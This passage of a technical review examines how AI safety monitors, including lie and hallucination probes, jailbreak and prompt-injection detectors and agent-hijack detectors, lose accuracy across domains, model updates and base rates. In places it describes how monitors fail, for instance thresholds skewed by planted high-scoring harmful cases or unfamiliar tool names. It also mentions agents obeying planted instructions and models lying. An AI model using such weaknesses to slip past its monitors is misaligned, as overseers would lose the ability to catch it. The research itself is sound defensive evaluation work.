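All six transferred scores are above chance. Their mean is 0.726, against 0.827 in the monitors' original domains, so the monitors lost 31% of their above-chance performance, much less than the 78% in Vaddi and Vaddi's matrix. The trivia monitor did better on biomedical questions than on trivia, although a biomedical monitor would have scored 0.101 higher. The biomedical monitor did badly on trivia, with a source drop of 0.343 and a target gap of 0.185, so testing only one direction would have given a misleading picture.

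The comparison is imperfect because Cavus and colleagues used a single model, and two of their three subjects are general knowledge. They also removed the questions that the model answered inconsistently, which probably made the monitoring task easier. Even so, their results make it likely that the change of task accounts for a good part of the loss that Vaddi and Vaddi measured.

They also weaken the conclusion that different domains have different hallucination neurons. The biomedical monitor and the web-question monitor shared no neurons, yet each performed above chance on the other's questions. Many neurons carry nearly the same signal, and the penalty selects a few of them more or less arbitrarily, so two monitors can use different neurons and still detect much the same thing.

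### Why pooled cross-validation overstates transfer

A developer with data from several sources may pool it and use five-fold cross-validation. The developer shuffles the data, splits it into five parts, trains a monitor on four of them and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until every part has served as the test set. Each source contributes cases to all five parts, so the monitor is tested on new cases from sources that were also in its training data.

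In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much difference this makes for monitors that detect malicious prompts. Fomin used 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts included attempts to get round a model's safety training, instructions planted in e-mails and ordinary harmless requests. The monitors were activation probes on four language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Fomin scored them first with cross-validation on the pooled data and then with one dataset left out at a time.

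The AUROC was 0.080 to 0.165 higher in cross-validation than on datasets left out of training, depending on the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 on the left-out datasets, which means the share of pairs that the probe ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

The way the collection was put together explains much of this. It had 17 datasets after two similar ones were merged, and six of these contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A classifier that recognises which dataset a prompt came from can label every prompt in those eleven correctly without detecting any attack. If it also gave each prompt in the other six the more common label in its dataset, it would be right for about 90% of the whole collection. The datasets are also easy to recognise, since a classifier trained to identify them from the activations that the probes read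 was right for 89% of prompts.

This trick fails when the prompts come from a new source. One harmless dataset consists of e-mails from Enron, the American energy company. When the training data included other Enron e-mails, the Llama probe flagged 0.8% of the Enron e-mails it was tested on. When the training data included none, it flagged 17.4% of a different sample. A business that relied on the first figure would get about twenty times as many false alarms as it expected.

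One-sided datasets explain only part of the loss. On five datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts, Fomin still found accuracy 12.5 points higher in cross-validation than in leave-one-dataset-out testing. Some of the fall in the pooled AUROC may come from the pooling itself, which compares scores across datasets even though a different probe scores each one. If one probe gives generally higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC falls even if each probe ranks its own cases well.

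Fomin did not prove that recognising the dataset causes the loss. Removing 14 features that depended on particular datasets changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its sources also failed to close the gap.

The difference that Fomin measured is close to a target gap, because both probes are trained on many datasets and only the cross-validation probe has also seen examples from the target. A cross-validation score is a fair forecast of performance on more prompts from the same 18 datasets, but it gives little information about performance on a new dataset.

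Leaving a single dataset out of training can still overstate how well a monitor will work in a new sector. Two of Fomin's datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist of direct requests for harmful content and are very similar. The probe caught 71% of these requests on average when one dataset was left out at a time, but 45% when both were. A hospital should ask for a test that leaves out every medical dataset, because training a monitor on one medical dataset and testing it on another doesn't measure a change of sector.

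### Perfect transfer from a shared template

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports the opposite result, a transfer matrix with no loss. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, answered questions about 12 facts in each of three topics (geography, science and history), once honestly and once with a lie. Nyoma trained an activation probe to separate lies from honest answers in one topic and tested it in the other two. The AUROC was 1.000 in every cell, so both the source drop and the target gap were zero.

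Nyoma points out that every request for a lie used the same template, which invited the model to play a fiction game, while every honest request was a short, direct question. The probe may therefore have learned to recognise the template. Searching the prompt for the word "game" would presumably also have scored 1.000 in every cell. Adding more facts wouldn't help, because every request for a lie would still use the template.

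A later experiment in the same paper changed the template by training the probe on lies told in the fiction game and testing it on lies told in a bluffing game, or the reverse. The mean AUROC was 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 across families. These scores are well above chance, so the probe had learned something besides the wording of one template. But the bluffing prompts also asked the model to make someone believe a falsehood, so the probe could still have been detecting the request to deceive rather than the deception.

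Prompt length is another possible cue, since the prompts for lies were longer. Nyoma added meaningless filler to the honest prompts to make the lengths equal. Probes still transferred between two of the three model families, but for probes moved from Qwen to the third, Phi-3, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to almost zero. The filler may have disrupted Phi-3, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

Vaddi and Vaddi changed both the task and the subject, which can make transfer look worse than it is. In Nyoma's first experiment, a cue unrelated to the subject stayed the same everywhere, which can make transfer look better than it is.

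### What a sound design needs

A study needs a within-target control, which is a monitor trained and tested in the target sector. Without one, the move from general knowledge to code would look like the worst failure of transfer in Vaddi and Vaddi's matrix, even though no monitor did well on code. The control should use the same method and, if possible, the same amount of training data as the transferred monitor. Its test cases should not share a source document, task or template with its training cases, or its score will be too high for the reason Fomin describes. For example, when Abbasi and colleagues trained and tested detectors within AgentDojo, they did not split the runs of any user task between the training and test data.

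The study should also change one factor at a time. For hallucination monitors in finance and medicine, a developer could write free-text and multiple-choice questions in both subjects, train a monitor on the free-text finance questions and test it on all four sets. If the score falls on multiple-choice finance questions but holds on free-text medical ones, the change of format caused the loss. If the reverse happens, the change of subject caused it. The study should use the same language model throughout, because changing the model lowers the score by itself, as Bakker and Louizos's experiment, described earlier, showed.

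The factors are harder to separate for agent monitors, because hospitals and banks differ in both their tools and their subject matter. A developer could still rename the bank's tools and test the monitor on bank sessions that are otherwise unchanged. Any loss would then come from the unfamiliar names.

Finally, a study needs a simple baseline that reads only surface content, such as word counts or prompt length, tested on the same matrix as the monitor. If the baseline transfers as well as an activation probe, the transfer is no evidence that the probe detects anything deeper. If both do well in the sector they were trained on and badly in others, their scores in the training sector may rest on surface cues. For Nyoma's first experiment, a search for one word would have been a sufficient baseline. For Vaddi and Vaddi's finance task, the baseline could be a classifier that sees only which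 of the three labels the model chose. If that classifier scored close to 0.811 in finance, the finance monitor would have learned little about hallucination that could transfer to law.

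## Why a monitor can rank well and still raise bad alerts

A monitor moved from a bank to a hospital can keep its AUROC and still give staff more false alarms than they can handle. AUROC measures how well the monitor ranks cases and doesn't depend on the threshold or the base rate, so a move can worsen any one of the ranking, the error rates or the precision without worsening the other two.

### A shift that leaves the ranking intact

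Suppose the monitor's scores for the bank's normal sessions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for hijacked sessions follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. With a threshold of 1.645, the false-alarm rate is 5% and the detection rate is 64%. The difference between a random hijacked score and a random normal one has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so the hijacked score is higher 92% of the time, which makes the AUROC 0.92.

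At the hospital, every score is 1 higher, for example because its tools are unfamiliar. The AUROC is still 0.92, but far more normal sessions now score above the threshold. The table also includes a case where every score is 1 lower. The base rate is 2% in all cases.

| | Bank | Hospital, scores 1 higher | Hospital, scores 1 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 26% | 0.4% |
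| Detection rate | 64% | 91% | 26% |
| Alerts per 10,000 sessions | 618 | 2,726 | 92 |
| Precision | 21% | 7% | 56% |

The precision formula given earlier is easier to interpret as odds. With b for the base rate, r for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate,

correct alerts per false alarm = b / (1 − b) × r / f

At a base rate of 2%, the first factor is 1/49. The ratio r/f is 12.8 at the bank but only 3.5 at the hospital with the higher scores, because the monitor catches more attacks there but its false alarms increase by a much larger factor.

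When the scores fall, precision rises to 56%, but the monitor misses three attacks in four. Staff who reviewed only the alerts would have good reason to think it works well, because they would not see the attacks it missed.

### Precision when bad cases are rare

A change in the base rate alone can do as much damage, as the invented monitor's precision at four base rates shows:

| Base rate | At the bank's error rates | With every score 1 higher |
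|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 78% |
| 10% | 59% | 28% |
| 2% | 21% | 7% |
| 0.2% | 2.5% | 0.7% |

Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. The mistake is easy to make with test sets because they usually contain a far higher share of bad cases than real use does. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tests detectors of failed agent runs on 165 runs, 144 of them failures, and reports precision of 97% to 99%. It warns that no real deployment fails that often. Those figures imply a ratio r/f of about 5 to 14, so if only 5% of runs failed, precision would be roughly 20% to 43%.

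*StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for rogue agents, reports precision on a test set in which 8.1% of runs are rogue. A language model acting as judge caught 95.4% of the rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of the good ones, which gives a precision of 60%. The paper calls the 8.1% base rate realistic, but if 1% of runs were rogue, the same judge would have a precision of 15%. A pattern-matching guard in the same test caught 86% of the rogue runs and flagged 78% of the good ones. Its precision was 8.9%, barely better than picking runs at random.

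For fabricated references in scientific papers, *HALLMARK* (2026) puts the realistic base rate at 1% to 5% of entries. At a 2% base rate, about 24 of every 25 entries that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms. The paper adds that a benchmark's ranking of tools by precision holds at any base rate, because it depends only on the ratio of the detection rate (r) to the false-positive rate (f). That is true as long as r and f don't change, but moving to another sector can change both, and by different amounts for different tools.

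The formula also shows how low the false-alarm rate must be to reach a given precision. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical actions before they happen, calls a monitor informative if it catches at least 75% of bad cases with a precision of at least 70%. None of the models it tested met both conditions at a base rate of 8%. At that rate, a monitor that catches exactly 75% of bad cases needs a false-alarm rate of at most 2.8% to qualify. The limit falls to 0.7% at a base rate of 2%, and to 0.06% at a base rate of 0.2%.

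### AI-text detectors on unfamiliar subjects

At such strict limits, a modest fall in AUROC can accompany a large fall in detection. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to tell human writing from machine writing. Their main collection, MAGE, covers ten domains and contains machine texts from 27 models. They ran a leave-one-domain-out test on all ten domains. The same models wrote the machine texts throughout, so only the subject and style of writing changed.

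| | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All ten domains in training | 0.982 | 80.1% |
| Average of the left-out domains | 0.934 | 58.8% |
| Left out: Reddit arguments | 0.987 | 86.6% |
| Left out: stories | 0.971 | 55.2% |
| Left out: scientific writing | 0.953 | 72.0% |
| Left out: news summaries | 0.825 | 27.4% |

The average AUROC fell by 0.048 and the average detection rate by 21 percentage points. The two measures also rank the domains differently. The detector had a higher AUROC on stories than on scientific writing, but its detection rate on stories was 17 points lower. AUROC averages over every threshold, including lenient ones that nobody would use, whereas the detection rate at 1% false alarms depends on how machine texts compare with the few highest-scoring human texts. Each left-out domain had at most 500 human texts, so 1% is five texts or fewer, and the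 figures for single domains are rough. The first row also comes from a different test split.

These detection rates are optimistic because Shen and colleagues set each 1% threshold on the left-out texts themselves, which assumes that someone has already found the right threshold for the new domain. The detector gave 60.4% of the human texts from left-out domains a probability of at least 95% of being machine-written. The AUROC stayed high, so most machine texts must have scored even closer to 100%. If 2% of texts were machine-written, a 95% threshold would give a precision of at most about 3%, even if the detector caught every machine text. With the threshold set correctly for each domain, precision would be about 55%.

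Some moves went well. A detector trained on MAGE had an AUROC of 0.997 on finance answers and 0.976 on medical answers, both from a collection that compares people's answers with ChatGPT's. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 97% of the machine-written finance answers and 82% of the medical ones. Another detector, trained on MIRAGE, had an AUROC of 0.920 on academic writing but caught only 4% of the machine-written texts. The invented monitor has the same AUROC and would catch 37% at a 1% false alarm rate, so a buyer can't tell from the AUROC alone which of these results to expect.

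### From a good score to a usable alarm

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, examined what a developer has to check before turning a probe's score into an alarm. The developer must decide whether a case is a single step or a whole session, because a monitor that scores every step can raise a false alarm at any of them. If the false-alarm rate per step is 5% and the errors are independent, a normal session of ten steps has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the errors always coincide, the chance is still 5%. Testing single steps therefore can't establish the false-alarm rate per session. A hospital with longer sessions than the bank's could get more false alarms even if the scores don't shift.

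Setting the threshold also requires enough good cases. One of Gao's four data sets had only 23, too few to support even a 10% limit with 95% confidence, so Gao set no threshold for it.

Even a well-supported threshold is of little use if the bad cases don't score clearly above the highest-scoring good ones. On a data set of high-stakes requests, Gao's best monitor had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of the bad cases at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%. To predict whether a model would refuse a request, Gao trained another monitor to do well at low false-alarm rates instead of across all rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold for a 10% limit, its detection rate rose from 78% to 81% and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A developer who chose by AUROC would have picked the worse monitor for that limit. Gao had already seen the test results,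 and a version trained for a 5% limit did worse, so the experiment shows only that AUROC and performance at a given threshold can move in opposite directions.

The threshold then has to keep false alarms low on new cases. Gao used probes in AgentDojo to predict whether an agent that had just read planted instructions would carry them out. Each case combined up to ten attempts at the same task. Gao set a threshold on 100 cases to keep the false alarm rate below 10%, but the rate was 18.7% on 75 test cases built from other user tasks. If both groups had come from the same distribution, the probability of a rate that high would have been about 0.2%. The model and the benchmark were the same, so changing the tasks was apparently enough to push false alarms above the limit.

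A second probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which an attack succeeded. This is partly because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the detection rate counts whole cases. Still, a developer who saw only the AUROC would have expected the probe to catch some cases.

An overall false-alarm rate can also hide large differences between kinds of work. In the same test, a monitor that read only text and other visible information raised two false alarms at the 5% threshold, an overall rate of 2.7%. Both were among the 14 cases that used the messaging service Slack, a rate of 14%, though 14 cases are too few to establish the rate for Slack. But if one kind of work does produce more false alarms, a hospital that does more of it than the bank will have a higher overall rate, even if the rate for each kind of work is the same at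 both.

### The same failure when only the model changes

The threshold can fail even when the monitor stays in its sector and reads the same prompts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set activation probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with a later version without changing the probes or thresholds. Across 18 such comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one, while no AUROC changed by more than 0.006. None of the 18 probes needed attention by the AUROC criteria Duan used in the model-update experiments described earlier.

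| Update | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base model to chat model | 0.917 to 0.911 | 1.0% to 15.1% | 40% to 79% |
| Mistral 7B chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.978 to 0.973 | Down by about 95% | 74% to 37% |

These match the two directions in the invented example. At a base rate of 2%, the first update would cut precision from 44% to 10%. The second would probably go unnoticed, because its main symptom is a lack of alerts.

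Shire and Kim also tested how much of the change in the false-alarm rate a uniform shift in scores explains. Moving the scores of all harmless cases by the same amount reproduced the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 73% of 63 comparisons. Letting the spread of those scores change as well raised that share to 90%. A uniform shift is therefore a fair first approximation, though it worked less well where the rate had changed most.

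Thresholds failed more often after some kinds of update than others. Eight of the nine thresholds failed in a first group of updates, most of which replaced a base model with its chat version. Only three of nine failed in a second group, where most of the models had already had chat training. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently for the two groups, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference.

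### Setting the threshold again

Recalibration means keeping the monitor and its scores but choosing a new threshold with local data. If the hospital's staff can confirm that a set of local sessions is normal, they can set the threshold at the score that 5% of those sessions exceed. In the invented example with higher scores, that threshold is 2.645. The false-alarm rate returns to 5%, and because the hijacked sessions' scores rose by the same amount as the normal sessions' scores, the detection rate returns to 64%.

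This method needs no hijacked sessions, which are hard to find, but it controls only the false-alarm rate. Suppose the normal sessions' scores had risen by 1 while the hijacked sessions' scores stayed the same. The same procedure would still give a 5% false-alarm rate, but the detection rate would be 26%. Precision at a base rate of 2% would be about 10%, compared with 21% at the bank.

Shire and Kim reset their thresholds this way after the first nine updates, and the false-alarm rate returned to within 2% of its target every time. For the first Mistral update in the table, the detection rate after the reset was 35%, slightly below the original 40%. They could reuse their old harmless prompts because the prompts hadn't changed. A hospital can't reuse the bank's normal sessions, because it needs to know how its own normal sessions score.

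A threshold set on harmless cases from one source can be badly wrong for another. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. They set thresholds to give a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 curated instructions. On messages from real chatbot users, one detector's false-alarm rate was 12% to 27%, depending on the language model. Recalibrating on real messages controlled false alarms better, but it also showed that detectors with a high AUROC could miss most attacks of a particular type.

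Making the threshold stricter in advance does not replace the need for local data. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) studied guardrails that compare texts for similarity. One threshold flagged none of 192 legitimate replies during calibration, but when the request templates and source formats changed, it flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of another's. For the first model, the threshold also cut the number of real problems caught from 11 of 19 to one.

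If nobody has time to label sessions, the hospital can use unlabelled ones to set a threshold that produces a chosen number of alerts. The bank's monitor flagged 6.2% of all sessions, so the hospital could pick the score that 6.2% of its own sessions exceed. If 2% of them are hijacked, as at the bank, the threshold is still 2.645. But if 10% are hijacked, attacks make up most of the alerts, and the threshold has to rise to keep the total at 6.2%, which lowers the detection rate to 46%. If no session is hijacked, staff still get the same number of alerts, all of them false. The method restores the workload, but it restores the error rates only if the base rate is the same and the scores of hijacked and legitimate sessions have shifted together.

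Shire and Kim saw this effect when they reset thresholds on unlabelled prompts. The method worked well when 1% of the prompts were harmful both before and after the update. When the share rose to 5%, the detection rate in seven of the nine comparisons fell from around 40% before the update to between 21% and 23% after it. Abbasi and colleagues had mixed results when they used 200 unlabelled agent sessions from an unfamiliar area to reproduce an earlier alert rate. One detector's false-alarm rate fell from above 50% to between 22% and 31%, but another's detection rate fell to between 12% and 27% at an assumed base rate of 2%.

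Mislabelled or planted cases can also distort the threshold. With 1,000 supposedly harmless prompts and a 1% limit on false alarms, the threshold lies near the tenth-highest score. Shire and Kim added harmful prompts with very high scores until they made up ten of the 1,000. This pushed the threshold above the score of every harmless prompt, and the probe then caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts. A hospital that unknowingly counts hijacked sessions as normal when it sets the threshold will make its monitor less sensitive.

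### What a new threshold can't repair

Moving the threshold changes which scores raise an alert but not the scores themselves, so it can't change the ranking. Separate thresholds for different groups, such as hospital departments, are a partial exception. They have the same effect as adding a different constant to each group's scores, which can improve the ranking across the whole hospital but not within a department.

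Sometimes a monitor ranks cases well and most of the problem is its threshold. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails on OmniCompliance, the collection of regulatory cases on which WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 did badly in Hu and colleagues' tests. WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.875 but an F1 of only 0.12 at its built-in threshold. Recalibrating it with ten labelled pairs of cases raised its F1 to 0.72. For a small version of Llama Guard 3, which had an AUROC of 0.749, F1 rose from 0.27 to 0.58. Poorly placed thresholds may therefore explain much of the apparent inability to recognise violations. The AUROCs still call for caution, because a simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.896 on the same collection without seeing the rules.

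In other cases the ranking fails along with the threshold. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes five probes that separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of at least 0.996 on the original type of data. On a set with 70 harmless requests closely matched to harmful ones, the AUROC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86, and the old thresholds flagged 48 to 69 of the 70. A stricter threshold would reduce those false alarms but also detect fewer harmful requests. If the scores followed normal curves like those in the invented example, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect only about 18% to 45% of harmful requests.

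The hospital would have to change the scores to improve the ranking, and that usually takes local examples of both good and bad cases. Shen and colleagues adapted their text detector to each domain left out of its training data, using ten labelled human texts and ten labelled machine texts, and then combined the adapted version with the original. The average detection rate at 1% false alarms rose from 58.8% to 69.0%, which closed about half the gap to the 80.1% the detector achieved when trained on all ten domains.

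## Monitors of agent behaviour in unfamiliar domains

When a monitor that reads an agent's actions moves to a new sector, it often has to score calls to tools it has never seen. To study this, Abbasi and colleagues first reviewed eleven published evaluations of detectors for agent sessions. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation varied its own share. Six did not test on data from a second source, and none tested only on tools that were absent from the training data.

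### The sessions and the detectors

The main data came from *AgentDrift*. Its 12,536 sessions, all written by the language model Llama 3.3 70B, span the five domains: 4,000 ordinary sessions, 1,500 hard negatives, 1,500 failed attacks and 5,536 hijacked sessions. In a full hijack, the agent serves the attacker until the session ends. In a partial hijack, it obeys the attacker for a step or two and then returns to the user's task. In a delayed hijack, it continues the user's task for a while before obeying the attacker. In the dataset's own tests, a simple classifier that used surface features caught 88% of the full hijacks, but only 8% of the partial ones and 23% of the delayed ones.

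Abbasi and colleagues compared five trained detectors with AlignmentCheck, the prompted monitor that checks whether an action serves the user's request. The AUROCs below are for new AgentDrift sessions from familiar domains.

| Detector | What it reads | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Ten features such as the number of steps and of distinct tools, but no tool names | 0.830 |
| Combined | The same features and a count of calls to each tool | 0.879 |
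| Sequence | The same features and the order of the tool calls | 0.936 |
| Step-embedding | The text of each step, converted to numbers by a general-purpose language encoder | 0.998 |
| Word-frequency | All the text in the session, as single words and pairs of words | 0.999 |
| Prompted (Llama 3.3 70B) | The user's request and the agent's actions | 0.856 |
| Prompted (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | The same | 0.817 |

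The behaviour and combined detectors are logistic regressions, which add up weighted features. The sequence detector is a small recurrent neural network, which reads calls in order. The step-embedding detector is a copy of *DriftNet*, rebuilt from its description because its code wasn't available. The original's reported F1 was 0.983 on tasks absent from its training data, and the copy reached 0.973 under slightly different conditions. The *DriftNet* paper advises caution about such scores. The invented users and companies in *AgentDrift* follow a pattern, and looking up these identities alone classifies 86% of sessions correctly.

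### When the tools are new

Tool coverage is the share of tool calls in the test data that use a tool also found in the training data. If a monitor is trained on a bank's sessions and tested on a hospital's, and 600 of the hospital's 6,000 tool calls go to an e-mail tool that is the only tool the two share, coverage is 10%.

The detectors performed about as well on new tasks while coverage stayed at 100%. On 35 tasks absent from training, the combined detector's AUROC rose by 0.023 and the sequence detector's fell by 0.020, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. New users and companies also made no measurable difference. All AgentDrift tasks within a domain use the same set of tools, so a supplier could truthfully report good results on "unseen tasks" without having tested any unseen tools.

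The researchers then left one domain at a time out of the training data, which removed all of that domain's tools and reduced coverage to zero. In the table, "familiar" means that the training data included the domain.

| AUROC | Medical | Banking | Web | E-mail | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence, familiar | 0.916 | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.966 | 0.944 |
| Sequence, held out | 0.639 | 0.736 | 0.726 | 0.671 | 0.695 |
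| Combined, familiar | 0.786 | 0.853 | 0.927 | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| Combined, held out | 0.745 | 0.828 | 0.862 | 0.739 | 0.814 |
| Behaviour, familiar | 0.793 | 0.832 | 0.886 | 0.804 | 0.845 |
| Behaviour, held out | 0.808 | 0.854 | 0.896 | 0.792 | 0.852 |
| Step-embedding, held out | 0.959 | 0.917 | 0.904 | 0.950 | 0.938 |
| Prompted (Llama), held out | 0.829 | 0.864 | 0.925 | 0.890 | 0.855 |

The sequence detector lost 0.277 in medicine and 0.179 in banking. These losses are close to target gaps, because the comparison is with a detector whose training included the same domain. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since banking has 256 full hijacks and every other domain has 720.

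On the full AgentDrift test set, the sequence detector performed best, followed by the combined detector and then the behaviour detector. This order was reversed in all five held-out domains, so a hospital that chose among the three by their scores at a bank would have picked the worst one for its own use.

A new domain brings new subject matter as well as new tools, so Abbasi and colleagues also ran a test that changed only the tool names. They hid a random selection of the names in test sessions from familiar domains. When every name was hidden, the sequence detector's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674, about as low as in the held-out domains, so unfamiliar names alone were enough to cause a loss of that size. The combined detector's AUROC fell steadily, to 0.825 when 48% of calls went to known tools and to 0.787 when none did. The behaviour detector did not use tool names and stayed at 0.830,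 so counting tools no longer gave an advantage once about half the calls went to unknown tools.

### Why unfamiliar tools reverse the order

The combined detector calculates the log-odds of an attack, the logarithm of the probability of an attack divided by the probability of none:

log-odds = tool part + behaviour part + constant

In a domain with no known tools, every tool count is zero, so the tool part of the score is the same for every session and the ranking depends only on the behaviour part. But the weights in that part were trained together with the tool counts, so they rank sessions worse than the weights of the behaviour detector, which was trained on behaviour alone.

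The fixed tool part causes a separate problem because it adds 1.65 to 1.90 to the log-odds of every session, which multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by about five to seven. Only 11% to 15% of training sessions had a tool part that high. A detector that was not trained on a hospital's tools will therefore score all the hospital's sessions as suspicious.

Something similar happens in the sequence detector, which represents each tool by 32 numbers that it learns in training. It keeps another 32 for unknown tools, but never learns useful values for these numbers because the training data contains no unknown tools. Every call in a held-out domain uses these untrained numbers. As a result, the average log-odds of good sessions were 6.5 higher than in training, compared with 0.5 higher in familiar domains.

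Dropout, a method that hides some inputs during training, largely fixes this. Abbasi and colleagues replaced each tool name in the sequence detector's training data with the "unknown" marker 20% of the time, so the detector learned to score sessions with some names missing. Its AUROC rose to between 0.747 and 0.870 in the held-out domains and did not fall in familiar ones, where it was 0.943. In unfamiliar domains, it then performed about as well as the combined detector, though still slightly worse than the behaviour detector in all five.

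The same remedy, dropout, made the combined detector rank sessions almost identically to the behaviour detector. It kept the tool counts from hurting detection, but it couldn't make them informative about tools that nobody had counted.

The step-embedding detector has no untrained input of this kind. Its encoder was pretrained on general text, so it can place a new tool name near names with similar meanings. This probably helps explain its scores of 0.904 to 0.959 in held-out domains. However, the sessions also share an author, and the results on AgentDojo show how much that can matter.

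### False alarms in held-out domains

With thresholds set to catch 80% of the attacks in training, the combined detector's false-alarm rate was 12% to 32% in familiar domains and 50% to 72% in held-out ones. The sequence detector's rate was at most 7% in familiar domains but 44% to 76% in three of the held-out ones. Some copies of the sequence detector flagged too much and others too little, even though they differed only in their random starting values. The behaviour detector's threshold still worked in four of the five domains.

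The step-embedding detector ranked sessions well everywhere, but its threshold failed too. In medicine its false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 4.6%. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision would fall from about 94% to at most 31%, even if it caught every attack. In banking it missed attacks instead, catching only 35% of them. Training on unknown tool names therefore can't fully solve the problem, because a threshold can fail even when the detector has learned to handle every kind of input it receives.

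Recalibration on unlabelled sessions, described earlier, reduced the combined detector's false alarms, but the sequence detector still missed most attacks. Recalibration can bring the number of alerts back to what staff can handle, but those alerts will miss most hijacked sessions if the detector no longer ranks such sessions among the most suspicious.

False alarms also depend on what the good sessions contain, even in familiar domains. The combined detector flagged 12% of ordinary sessions and 39% of hard negatives. At a base rate of 2%, its precision would be 11.7% if all good sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A hospital whose staff often receive genuine security warnings or urgent requests could therefore see much lower precision than a bank with the same base rate. Attackers can also influence some of the cues these detectors use.

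### From AgentDrift to AgentDojo

Each held-out domain still came from AgentDrift. For a harder test, Abbasi and colleagues trained the detectors on AgentDrift and applied them to recorded AgentDojo runs of five commercial language models on office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Removing runs with fewer than two tool calls left 392 normal and 2,294 compromised runs. Only seven of AgentDojo's 67 tools occur in AgentDrift, and tool coverage was 7.5%.

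| AUROC on AgentDojo | Trained on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step-embedding | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word-frequency | 0.520 | 0.996 |

No transferred detector did measurably better than chance. The combined detector, for example, flagged 22.4% of normal runs and 22.5% of compromised ones. The second column shows that AgentDojo's attacks can be detected, since the same kinds of detector learned to find them when trained on other AgentDojo tasks. The behaviour detector's failure is less clearly due to transfer, because it was only moderately good even when trained on AgentDojo.

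The step-embedding detector kept an AUROC above 0.9 in every held-out domain but fell to 0.481 when the collection changed. Testing on one held-out domain of a collection can evidently miss almost all of the loss that appears on a different collection.

The word-frequency detector's results suggest why. A detector can score almost perfectly on either collection by recognising how the data was made, but this does not help it on the other. In AgentDrift, the word "2026" occurs in 74% of ordinary training sessions and only 5% of hijacked ones, a difference unrelated to hijacking. Removing digits barely lowered the score, because many other words left over from the generating model's templates separate the classes equally well. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases from the attacks occur in 99.6% of compromised runs and in no normal run, so searching for them would give an AUROC of 0.998.

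The two collections also define a bad case differently. AgentDrift counts a session as hijacked if even one step served the attacker, whereas AgentDojo counts a run as compromised only if the attacker achieved their goal. The figures depend on whether failed attacks count as good cases. Adding 4,987 of them to AgentDojo's good cases raised the transferred detectors' AUROCs to between 0.57 and 0.65, because detectors trained on AgentDrift gave failed attacks even lower scores than they gave normal runs.

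Abbasi and colleagues say they can't tell from their evidence which of the many differences between the collections caused the failure. They tested one pair of collections in one direction, with few normal runs. AgentDrift is also an extreme case because its domains share no tools. When they left out one AgentDojo suite at a time, the combined detector did not consistently perform worse than the behaviour detector. A monitor moved between a bank and a hospital that share e-mail and calendar software might lose less performance than these experiments suggest.

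### The prompted monitor on AgentDojo

AlignmentCheck, a prompted monitor that was not trained on AgentDrift or AgentDojo, reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo with Llama and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. It beat every detector trained on AgentDrift by more than 0.4. Most analyses of the trained detectors repeated results the researchers already roughly knew, but they recorded their predictions for AlignmentCheck before running it.

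The alerts were again poor even though the ranking was good. With its built-in decision rule, the Llama version flagged 90.0% of compromised runs and 17.3% of normal ones. In a hospital with 10,000 sessions, 200 of them hijacked, those rates would give 180 correct alerts and about 1,700 false ones, a precision of 9.6%. The Claude version flagged almost as many compromised runs but only 3.8% of normal ones, which would give a precision of 32% in the same hospital (95% confidence interval 20% to 59%).

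However, the Claude version flagged 31.3% of the good sessions in AgentDrift, where its precision would be 5.4%. Hard negatives make up 27% of those sessions and could account for most of the difference. Either way, a hospital can't assume that a prompted monitor's false-alarm rate will stay the same just because nobody trained it on the bank's data.

Such a monitor also depends on tool names, though in a different way from the sequence detector. When the researchers hid every tool name in AgentDrift, the Llama version's AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.765. The monitor can interpret an unfamiliar tool if the name describes what the tool does. It would lose some of that advantage in a hospital that labels its tools with internal codes.

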